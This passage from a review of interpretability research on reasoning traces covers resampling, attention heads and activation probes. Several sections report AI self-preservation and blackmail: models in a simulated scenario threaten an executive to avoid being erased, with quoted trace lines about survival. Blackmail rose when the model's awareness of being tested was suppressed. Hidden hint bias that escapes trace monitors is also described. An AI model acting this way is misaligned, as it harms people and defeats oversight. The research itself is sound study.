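| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
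| Receiver heads and masking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Masking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Masking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The agreement is weak but consistent. Receiver heads and resampling were positively correlated in 18 of the 20 traces, and masking and resampling in 19. If the scores follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, a ρ of 0.20 means that a pair of sentences in the top half of one ranking is also in the top half of the other about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For a ρ of 0.34, the figure is about 62 percent.

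Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and that resampling is noisy. Both points are fair, and noise does lower correlations, but other factors could raise them. For example, if nearby sentences affect each other more under both masking and resampling, distance alone would make the two measures agree to some extent.

The evidence that the methods converge is strongest for types of sentence. Planning and backtracking rank highly with both resampling and receiver heads, because averaging over many sentences reveals even a weak tendency. Self-checks are an exception. They receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance, perhaps because they come late, when the answer is nearly settled. For a single sentence, a high score on one method is only weak evidence of a high score on another.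 Receiver heads are useful for choosing candidate sentences because they require no extra runs of the model, but researchers still need to resample before they call a particular sentence decisive.

### Court cases and longer traces

Planning sentences may matter especially in mathematics, because the choice of method often decides whether a solution succeeds. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to legal reasoning in a five-day training project, which they reported in an informal post. They used Claude to invent 92 criminal cases, then selected 18 in which the model's verdict varied from run to run. The anchors were mostly sentences that recalled facts. This could mean that verdicts depend more on which facts the model brings up than on how it plans. But the traces also contained many such sentences, so they would make up many of the anchors even if each one were no more influential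 than a planning sentence.

Average attention was a poor guide to importance in the legal traces. It went mainly to recent sentences, and its correlation with resampling scores was only 0.23. JeaniceK and colleagues also noticed very little overlap between the sentences that different methods ranked highly. Little overlap should be expected, because the correlations in the original study were only about 0.2, although JeaniceK and colleagues treated them as high and contrasted them with their own result. Their comparison was also informal, and they had run different methods on different models.

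They did find receiver heads in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, mostly in layers 19 to 31. Bogdan and colleagues had tested the same model on mathematics and found no such concentration in later layers, so which heads act as receiver heads may depend on the text.

Full attention patterns are hard to store for long traces because they grow with the square of the text's length. A single head's pattern for 100,000 tokens takes up about 20 gigabytes. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) introduces sparse tracing, which avoids storing full patterns by dividing the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens. For each block, the program repeatedly halves the candidate regions of earlier text and keeps those with the strongest attention scores. It then searches for the fewest links with which the model still produces the same next two tokens.

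In traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the blocks that attracted the most attention still stood out after the program discarded 97 to 99 percent of the links. In longer traces, these blocks included planning, uncertainty and self-checking, but in shorter ones calculations dominated. The heads that qualified as receiver heads also changed with the length of the text. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims. Matching two tokens is a lenient test, since a model can often predict the next two words of a sentence without the argument that led to it.

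Other researchers have found related attention patterns in reasoning models. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates heads that attend to nearby text from heads whose attention plots show vertical stripes, which mark tokens that many later tokens attend to. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used receiver heads to find anchors in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and many of these anchors were again planning or self-reflective sentences. Because it measured influence by attention, it supports the attention pattern but not the claim that these sentences change the outcome.

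### Heads that follow the trace during the answer

Receiver heads connect sentences within a trace. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, instead studied how three smaller distilled R1 models use the trace when they write the final answer. They found heads, most of them in the middle layers, through which answer tokens attend strongly to the trace, and called them reasoning-focus heads. Few of these were among the top retrieval heads, which copy facts from long texts, or the top induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.

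A receiver head keeps attending to the same few sentences, whereas a reasoning-focus head typically shifts its attention forward through the trace as the answer progresses. In Zhang and colleagues' plots, this shift often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has finished one solution and started checking it. *ATTNPO* (2026) also reports heads, mainly in middle and late layers, that attend to essential steps but not redundant ones while the model writes its solution.

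Zhang and colleagues used one reasoning-focus head to investigate a model's mistake. The model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) into the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct answer is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model wrote that C is 0 and dropped the −24. Attention averaged over all heads fell mostly on nearby words. The reasoning-focus head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is 0 and can be ignored, which suggests that the model had confused the missing cubic term with the constant. This diagnosis is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing the remark to see whether the mistake disappeared.

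Zhang and colleagues tested the link between trace and answer on simpler questions, using activation patching. One question was whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides, and its partner was the same question about a hexagon. They copied activations from one run into the other at the token where the trace states its conclusion. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch to the other answer, the effect reached about 0.5. It moved from the trace to the answer's position in roughly the layers that contain the reasoning-focus heads, although they did not test those heads individually. Because the patched token states the answer outright, the result shows that the model uses its written conclusion when it answers, but not that it depends on the steps leading up to that conclusion.

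## Comparing edited, resampled and judged reasoning steps

A reasoning trace is one draw from a distribution. A model may doubt its first idea in one run and follow it without question in the next. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace is therefore not enough to show what caused an answer. If a trace contains the sentence "I must survive" and ends in a threat, we can't tell from that trace how often the model would have made the threat without the sentence.

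Counterfactual importance is calculated from many continuations, but only the step that directly replaces the original has to differ from it in meaning. If the model writes the deleted idea two lines later, the answer may stay the same even though it depended on that idea.

### Deleting an idea until it stays away

Resilience is the number of deletions that an idea survives. Macar and colleagues measure it as follows:

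1. Delete the sentence and let the model continue from that point.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation that is closest in meaning to the deleted one.
3. If the two are similar enough, delete the new sentence as well and let the model continue from there.
4. Stop when nothing in the continuation resembles the original, and count the rounds in which the idea came back.

They then define a stricter score, importance++, which uses only the continuations in which the idea never returns:

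importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

This is the formula for counterfactual importance, except that every later sentence Tⱼ must now differ in meaning from the original sentence Sᵢ.

For example, suppose 90 of 100 continuations end in blackmail when the trace contains a plan to threaten someone. After an experimenter deletes the plan, the model returns to it in 80 of 100 continuations, and 72 of those end in blackmail. In the other 20 the plan never returns, and only 4 end in blackmail. The blackmail rate is therefore 20 percent in the continuations without the plan but 76 percent over all 100, so the plan seems to matter little when all 100 are counted.

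The stricter score is also biased, because it selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A model that blackmails someone usually writes down a plan to do so. Keeping only the continuations without such a plan therefore removes most of those that end in blackmail, so the plan scores highly largely because of the selection. A low score is easier to trust, since this selection would tend to raise scores.

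### Self-preservation and simulated blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI system that reads a fictional company's email. It learns that an executive named Kyle will erase it in seven minutes and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him. The reasoning traces in these cases often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which appear to state a motive.

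The team collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of deletion, the lowest resilience of any sentence type. Their importance++, a KL divergence, was about 0.001 to 0.003. For an evenly split outcome, a divergence of 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about three percentage points. Chance would produce an average divergence of about 0.01 between two sets of 100 runs, so these values are best read as no detectable effect. Inserting self-preservation sentences also barely changed the blackmail rate.

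The labelling makes this null result more convincing. Plans had the clearest influence under importance++, and the instructions to the labelling model put any plan that stressed survival into the self-preservation category, which should have raised that category's score. But plans are also the sentences most exposed to the selection bias in importance++, and all sentence types scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance.

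The result concerns sentences about survival, which are not the same as a drive to survive. The shutdown emails stay in the prompt after every deletion, so the threat could still influence the model without appearing in the trace. Macar and colleagues also do not treat their result as definitive, because their method cannot measure internal representations. An experimenter would have to change the emails to find out whether the threat itself matters.

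### Handwritten and resampled sentences

An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Macar and colleagues compared both by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts, ethical concerns or suggestions to pause. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model's trace, or taken from the same model's trace in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

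Off-policy sentences changed the rate of blackmail very little, while some resampled sentences eliminated it. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, which involved whistleblowing, and when the team inserted sentences at random points instead of the most influential points.

They also classified the model's immediate reaction, using a short stretch of text on either side of the insertion. The table gives percentages for blackmail and for mathematics problems. A third category, in which the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept its plan, makes up the rest.

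| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model rarely ignored resampled sentences, but they led to a new plan only slightly more often than other kinds of sentences did. In mathematics, handwritten sentences most often had an immediate effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On-policy edits therefore don't have an advantage in every setting.

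A model has no memory outside the text, so if an experimenter typed exactly the words the model would have sampled, the continuations would follow the same distribution. The difference between handwritten and resampled insertions must come from the sentences themselves. After one handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", the model went on discussing Kyle's keycard. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", addressed the idea just before it, that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The model then considered writing to the board about the risks of the shutdown. Some of the measured advantage of resampling may therefore come from more specific objections, which a careful experimenter could also write.

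Models may also behave differently if they notice tampering, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect edits with only modest accuracy and struggle to say what changed. The models detected edits to another model's trace about as well as edits to their own. A model could still react to an odd sentence without recognizing it as an edit.

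Other experiments use edits that resemble the original trace. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) prompts a model to act as an "evil mathematician" and write a plausible but wrong next step in the style of the previous ones. This avoids a change of style, but the reasoning model might never have made that mistake on its own.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that interventions on single steps were uninformative because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) addresses this redundancy by testing each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small numerical errors in all of them. A step that repeats an answer already given by earlier steps may have an effect only when those steps contain errors.

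*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) combines editing with resampling. It corrupts one step, lets the model rewrite everything after it, and scores the step by how often a successful trace then fails. Pruning traces by these scores raised the average score of the remaining steps from 0.41 to 0.88 on ten questions. Dropping low-scoring steps always raises the average, so the low starting average is better evidence of redundancy than the increase is.

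### How a hidden hint affects the trace

Resampling can also show how a hint influences a trace that never mentions it. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, 100 times each. They selected 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted wrong answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint. For each, they picked one trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint.

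They then copied the trace into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time. They gave the model the first sentence and let it continue 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace. This resembles activation patching, except that the experimenter moves text instead of internal activations.

The probability of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the transplanted part grew, with no single sentence responsible for the increase. Models also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider, and each choice looks reasonable on its own. If they are right, a monitor that looks for a false statement could find none.

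This experiment shows that the text carries the bias, since the model continued without the hint and still moved towards the hinted answer. It does not show how much of the rise came from the hint, because any trace that ends in answer B should make B more likely as more of it appears in the prompt. Transplanting unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answer would provide a baseline.

### Names and interview decisions

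The fourth experiment concerned a bias that is almost never mentioned in traces. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé appeared under four names, suggesting a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They used eight résumés for which the decision varied between runs, and the average interview rate was 46 percent.

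They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, and continued each trace once from every sentence. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, grouped similar sentences, and calculated how much the interview rate changed after each group. For all eight résumés, a reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

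Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview (r = 0.25, p = 0.004). This matches the direction of the bias in earlier experiments with these prompts. The correlation is weak, but it shows how a trace that discusses only qualifications can still be biased, because the name affects which qualifications the model mentions.

Macar and colleagues also estimate that the choice of sentences accounts for 77.5 percent of the gap between these two groups. That figure is less reliable because it comes from a regression on which sentences appeared, without any resampling, and such a regression would count a sentence's full correlation with the outcome as its effect. They point out elsewhere that "Therefore, the answer is no" predicts a rejection 99 percent of the time but has almost no causal effect, because it comes after the decision.

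### Importance as advantage

KL divergence measures how much the distribution of answers changed, but not which answers became more likely. Suppose the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 40 and 10 percent without a sentence, and 50, 10 and 40 percent with it. The divergence is about 0.42, even though the probability of A is the same. If A was the model's final answer, the sentence did not help produce it.

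Du and colleagues therefore use advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V is the probability of reaching the trace's final answer from the text so far (s), and Q is the same probability after adding step a.

In one of their examples, from a competition geometry problem, two sentences look almost equally important on the page but affect the probability of the model's eventual, correct answer differently. In the first, the model writes that it may have made "an error in the problem setup" and decides to check again, and the probability does not change. Later it writes, "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." The model then finds a wrong sign, and the probability rises from about 52 to about 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42.

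Advantage and counterfactual importance differ in how they treat predictable steps. If the model would write step a with probability π anyway, V is a mixture of Q (with weight π) and the average result of all other steps (with weight 1 − π). Subtracting V from Q gives

advantage = (1 − π) × (result with the step − average result of the alternatives)

Suppose 80 percent of continuations are correct after a particular sentence, compared with 40 percent after the alternatives. If the model writes that sentence 60 percent of the time, its advantage is 0.4 × (80 − 40) = 16 percentage points, but at 95 percent the advantage is only 2 points. A calculation that the answer depends on can therefore have an advantage near zero if the model was almost certain to carry it out.

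### Finding real jumps among noisy estimates

With 50 continuations before a step and 50 after it, a statistical test can reliably detect only changes of about 28 percentage points or larger. Detecting a change of 10 points would take almost 400 continuations at each position. A trace may have hundreds of steps, so some large differences will appear by chance.

Du and colleagues use changepoint detection instead. An algorithm divides the trace into stretches of roughly constant probability, separated by sudden jumps. If the probability is steady for 25 steps, the algorithm can pool 1,250 continuations from that stretch. They count a step as consequential only if they can locate a jump at exactly that step and the jump very probably exceeds 10 points.

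To check the method, they split the continuations in half and looked for the same jumps in both halves. Between 97 and 99 percent of the consequential steps appeared again, compared with only 10 to 36 percent when they tested each step separately.

The method suits sudden changes better than gradual ones. In a simulation where the probability climbed steadily over five steps, it wrongly attributed the change to a single step in 81 percent of cases. If the climb is slower, the method may identify no consequential step. It therefore tends to miss or misplace effects like the gradual influence of hints that Macar and colleagues describe.

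Even without hints, when Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode gave a wrong answer, the probability of that answer had climbed gradually in 59 percent of traces and suddenly in 24 percent. The gradual rise in the transplant experiment may therefore be partly a general feature of wrong answers.

Du and colleagues ran their own hint experiment on 100 stories in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The hint, which stayed in the prompt throughout, was an expert's view that the writer was not in the wrong. With the hint, 15 percent of traces had at least one consequential step, compared with 58 percent without it, and the answer was usually almost certain before the first step. This result is compatible with the transplant experiment, because a hint that stays in the prompt can determine the answer directly, while the biased text still influences the answer when the hint is gone.

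### Likely to succeed or already decided

With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces in which the correct answer was likely from start to finish rose from 24 to 61 percent. Du and colleagues estimate this likelihood by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning, so a high value at the first step doesn't establish their conclusion that the model has effectively solved these problems before it begins to respond. The model may still need to write out the reasoning, just as a person who can reliably multiply two long numbers on paper still needs the paper.

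Measuring what the model would answer if stopped at each step separates the two cases. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability of the answer at the end of each step. The model typically moved from intermediate guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in one step and well before the trace ended. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. The steps after that point were mostly unnecessary for the answer, but the same cannot be said of earlier steps, even those with zero advantage.

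### Can a reader pick out the important steps?

Developers often ask a language model to judge which steps of a trace matter. Du and colleagues tested whether such judges can find those steps. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step, then estimated that step's advantage. The team also fine-tuned models of the same sizes on measured values to create specialised critics.

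Only 1.8 percent of the steps in the main test were consequential, so a judge that labeled every step unimportant would be right 98 percent of the time. Du and colleagues therefore used PR-AUC, which is higher when a ranking places the few consequential steps near the top. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.02 here. Because the measurements are noisy, even a ranking based on the true advantages would score below 1. The team estimated this noise ceiling at about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict labels computed from the other half.

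The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. The critics did better, mainly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| Measure | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' PR-AUC | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Consequential steps among the critics' top 0.5 percent | 55 to 60% | 8 to 16% |
| Noise ceiling for that share | 61 to 62% | 72% |

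Critics may succeed on wrong answers partly because they can look for the step where the model states its answer. A model that can't find the right answer may spread its probability across several wrong answers until it states one of them, and the probability of that answer then jumps. When Du and colleagues instead measured movement towards the correct answer, the critics no longer did better, relative to chance, on wrong responses than on correct ones. The table therefore understates how hard it is to find the step where a solution became likely to fail.

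Du and colleagues take the results to mean that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. The limitation lies as much in the critic as in the text. The question, the trace so far and the model's weights determine the distribution of continuations, and resampling can measure a step's importance using nothing else. A critic has to predict how a particular model would continue, and a sentence that a weak model needs to reach the right answer may be unnecessary for a stronger one. Larger critics did no better than small ones, so a more capable critic may not solve the problem.

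### The cost of resampling and a cheaper method

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the amount of computation it requires, which makes it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. Measuring resilience requires further rounds of continuations. Du and colleagues had to leave out thinking-mode traces of more than 600 steps, which were 19 percent of the total. Their results therefore exclude the longest traces, where a guide to the important steps would be most useful.

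AttriCoT, from Wei and colleagues, measures how removing a sentence affects later ones. The model only processes the existing trace again with one sentence missing, so it generates no new text. A trace of 144 sentences with a six-sentence question needs 150 such passes, compared with about 14,400 continuations for resampling. Each pass is also faster than generating a continuation, because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel.

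This method estimates only how much each sentence contributed to the exact wording of the later ones. It cannot show what the language model would have written instead. Its linear model also adds up each sentence's contribution separately, so two sentences that state the same number can both get weights near zero even though later steps depend on that number. Adding tests that removed two sentences at a time doubled the computation and improved the scores on school mathematics by less than one percent. More data of this kind cannot fully solve the problem unless the linear model includes a term for combinations of sentences.

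On the same problems, AttriCoT beat the better of two versions of attention masking by 3 to 19 percent, depending on the model, which is less than the headline figure. On logic puzzles the two methods performed similarly, and masking did slightly better for one model.

Wei and colleagues also asked language models to rank the sentences. GPT-OSS-120B, with an example in the prompt, scored 136 on the traces of a distilled Llama model, compared with 231 for AttriCoT. This result, based on a different measure of importance, supports the finding that judges are poor at identifying important steps. A method that takes even less compute, which set the attention to a sentence to zero in one layer and estimated the effect on the output, scored only 107.

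*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) proposes another way to estimate a step's importance without editing the text. The method intervenes on the model's parameters and measures the change in the model's confidence in its answer. It assumes that the model internally predicts the next step before writing it.

### Why studies disagree about which steps matter

In the mathematics traces that Bogdan and colleagues resampled, plans and expressions of doubt had the most influence and calculations had little. Du and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt matter, but in thinking mode calculations ranked alongside them. In the blackmail scenario, plans had the most influence. In the criminal cases that JeaniceK and colleagues tested, most of the influential sentences were recalled facts.

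The task explains some of this. With the same model and measure, Du and colleagues found that doubts were the steps most often consequential on two sets of hard competition problems, while calculations were most often consequential on school mathematics. This makes sense if solving hard problems depends on noticing that an approach has failed, while solving easy ones depends on calculating correctly.

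Which steps matter most also depends on whether thinking mode is on. With it off, the same small model wrote few doubts and self-checks, but these were the steps most often consequential in its correct responses. Calculations ranked highest only with thinking mode on. Model size made less difference, since the rankings were fairly stable from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on the harder problems.

The choice of measure can change how types of sentence rank even when the traces stay the same. In the blackmail scenario, the types scored about equally until Macar and colleagues excluded the continuations in which the original sentence's idea returned. Calculations can score low on the other two measures for different reasons. They can score low on advantage because the model was likely to write them anyway, and on counterfactual importance because that measure's similarity filter may discard wrong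 sums.

The published comparisons usually change the task, the model and the measure at once, so readers cannot tell how much each contributes to the differences in results. A direct test would apply counterfactual importance, importance++ and advantage to the same set of continuations. This would need little extra sampling, because all three measures start from continuations sampled just before and just after each sentence.

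## Reading hidden states while the model reasons

Resampling estimates how a trace will end by running the model thousands of times. A probe can make a similar estimate while the model is still writing, because it reads activations that the model computes anyway.

To train such a probe, researchers collect complete traces and record the model's final answer to each question. They cut the traces at random points, give the probe the activations up to each cut, and train it to predict the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. They can then apply the probe at every point in a new trace and track how the probability of each answer changes.

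### Why a single token was not enough

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and on GPT-OSS 120B. Most of the questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Averaged over positions in the trace, a linear probe that read one token's activation predicted R1's final answer 31.9 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent by chance. An attention-pooling probe reached 88.0 percent.

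An attention-pooling probe works like an attention head with one fixed query. In its simplest form it computes

p = softmax(W Σₜ aₜhₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

where hₜ is the activation at token t, and training sets the query q and the classifier W. Suppose only three tokens in a trace of 1,000 carry clear information about the answer. A plain average gives those three 0.3 percent of the weight. If the query scores each of them 8 points above the rest, they get 90 percent. A single-token probe has to find the answer in whichever token comes last, and R1 apparently doesn't keep a readable copy of it at every token.

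The probe might have computed the answers itself instead of reading them from R1. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels, and it scored at chance. This control is weak, because a probe trained on random labels would score at chance even if it were powerful enough to solve the questions. The original probe's simplicity is stronger evidence that it read the answers from R1, since one weighted average and a linear classifier could hardly solve the questions alone. Without further training, that probe also predicted 67.8 percent of R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

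A model may not use information that a probe can decode from its hidden states. Later layers process activations through their own weight matrices, and if those matrices filter out the direction the probe relies on, the information has no effect on the output. To show that the model uses the information, researchers need to intervene, such as by patching in hidden states from failed traces or steering along a direction that represents confidence.

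### Three readings of the same partial trace

Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final answer from a partial trace. The first was forced answering, in which they read the model's probabilities for the four options. In the second, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash only the question and the text so far, and it had to predict which option the reasoning model would choose or reply that it could not tell yet.

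On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the outside reader reached similar accuracy later. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90 percent probability to R1's eventual answer before the trace began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative, meaning that it still reads like deliberation after the model has become strongly confident of its answer.

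The gap is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rise along the trace. If the probe, which uses the hidden states, goes from 85 to 95 percent while the reader, which uses the written text, goes from 35 to 95 percent, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.6 per trace, and the gap is 0.5. A gap near zero means the text and the hidden states gain information at about the same rate.

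| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On easy questions, which mostly need recall, R1 could usually have given its answer at the start of the trace, but on hard ones it developed its answer as it wrote. This fits the argument that hard problems force a model to use the trace as working memory. Difficulty also depends on the model, since probes at the start of the trace predicted answers to the same MMLU-Redux questions less accurately in the smaller distilled versions of R1.

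The measure compares slopes and ignores a constant lead. If the probe rises from 40 to 80 percent while the reader rises from 20 to 60, the gap is zero, although the probe is 20 points ahead throughout. R1's gap of 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that everything appeared in its text as soon as a probe could detect it. For GPT-OSS, the gap on hard questions was still about half as large as on easy ones.

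The outside reader was also instructed not to solve the question and to treat discussion of an option as neutral. The gap therefore measures what the trace discloses, which matters to anyone who relies on the trace alone. But without those instructions, a capable reader could often predict R1's answer to an easy question before seeing any of the trace, just by answering the question.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

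If the answer is settled early, a developer can stop the model and save the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80 percent on MMLU-Redux and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Their detailed results for R1 give different figures. Stopping at 95 percent confidence saved 68 percent of tokens on MMLU-Redux, and stopping at 80 percent confidence saved 50 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Both kept 97 percent of the original performance. The savings depend on the threshold, and the GPQA result suggests that even traces classed as genuine reasoning contain a lot of text the answer doesn't need.

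This method can change what a model does without further runs of the model. However, the probe chooses among four options and supplies the answer itself, so it could not finish an essay or a proof. The method also needs access to the model's activations.

### Checking or display

A model that keeps reasoning after reaching an answer may be checking it. Someone who is 95 percent sure of a sum can sensibly do it again, even though the second attempt usually changes nothing. The check is worthwhile because it occasionally changes the answer, but those few cases would barely affect an average over many questions.

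In one trace, for example, R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, and the probe at first favoured the answer that is correct for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer. Stopping the reasoning when the probe reached 90 percent would have produced the wrong answer.

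Boppana and colleagues looked for broader evidence in what they call inflection points, where the model backtracks, has a sudden realisation or reconsiders. If these were for show, they should be just as common when the model is already sure. In 215 of R1's 522 traces, the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that level. Those traces had 0.020 inflection points per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 compared with 0.096.

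They conclude that inflection points are genuine when they appear, and their abstract states that these occur almost exclusively in responses with large belief shifts (changes in the probe's prediction). A twofold difference doesn't support "almost exclusively". Part of that difference also follows from the definition, because a trace didn't count as confident if a doubt pushed confidence below 90 percent. The inflection points in the confident traces remain ambiguous, since neither a check that confirms the answer nor a doubt written for show would change the probe's prediction.

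The timing evidence is also inconclusive. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a belief shift as in other stretches, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, inflection points seemed to come before the shifts. The pattern changed considerably with the length of the window and how large a change had to be to count as a shift.

A more direct test would count how often, after the probe confidently predicts a wrong answer, the rest of the trace corrects it. If corrections are common, "theater" is the wrong word for that text, even if most of it changes nothing. Boppana and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both readings: training rewards reasoning models mainly for their final answers, so it does little to encourage them to be brief or to state when they have settled on one.

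### Words the model is disposed to write

A probe can find only the concepts its labels describe. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied representations inside Anthropic's Claude models without choosing the concepts in advance. They called a representation verbalizable if it makes the model more likely to write a particular word at some point, whether or not the word appears.

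Their method, the Jacobian lens, extends the logit lens, with which Brauer and colleagues read activations at filler tokens. It first multiplies each activation by a matrix that translates from its layer to the last one:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the activation at layer ℓ and token t would alter the last layer at the same token or a later one. Averaging over 1,000 prompts removes effects specific to one context. The output is a ranked list of words, each with its own direction in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions, typically up to 25. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

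When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time. To test whether the swap worked only because the "ant" direction contains a little of "6", the team also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animal worked about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model was using the animal before it had the answer.

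Another experiment shows how a probe can detect information in a form that the model hardly uses. The team averaged activations to find a conventional direction for each unspoken concept, then split each direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 percent of questions, and this fell to 6 percent when the team held the J-space part fixed.

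Even when information is in the J-space, a model may use it for some tasks and not others. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in the J-space, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

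### How hidden words relate to written ones

Written reasoning seems to partly replace the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The heaviest version of this ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as the working-memory account predicts.

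The hidden words can also conflict with the text. The team made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had rejected earlier. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the readout, yet in 88 percent of cases the model went on to argue for that option.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the blackmail scenario. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the readout contained "leverage" and "survival" before the model had written anything. Macar and colleagues found no detectable effect from written sentences about survival, but they could not test internal representations like these. The readout shows that such representations can exist. It does not show that they cause the threat, because Gurnee and colleagues intervened on different words. They removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicate that the model recognises a test. After this, the share of traces that called the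 scenario a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

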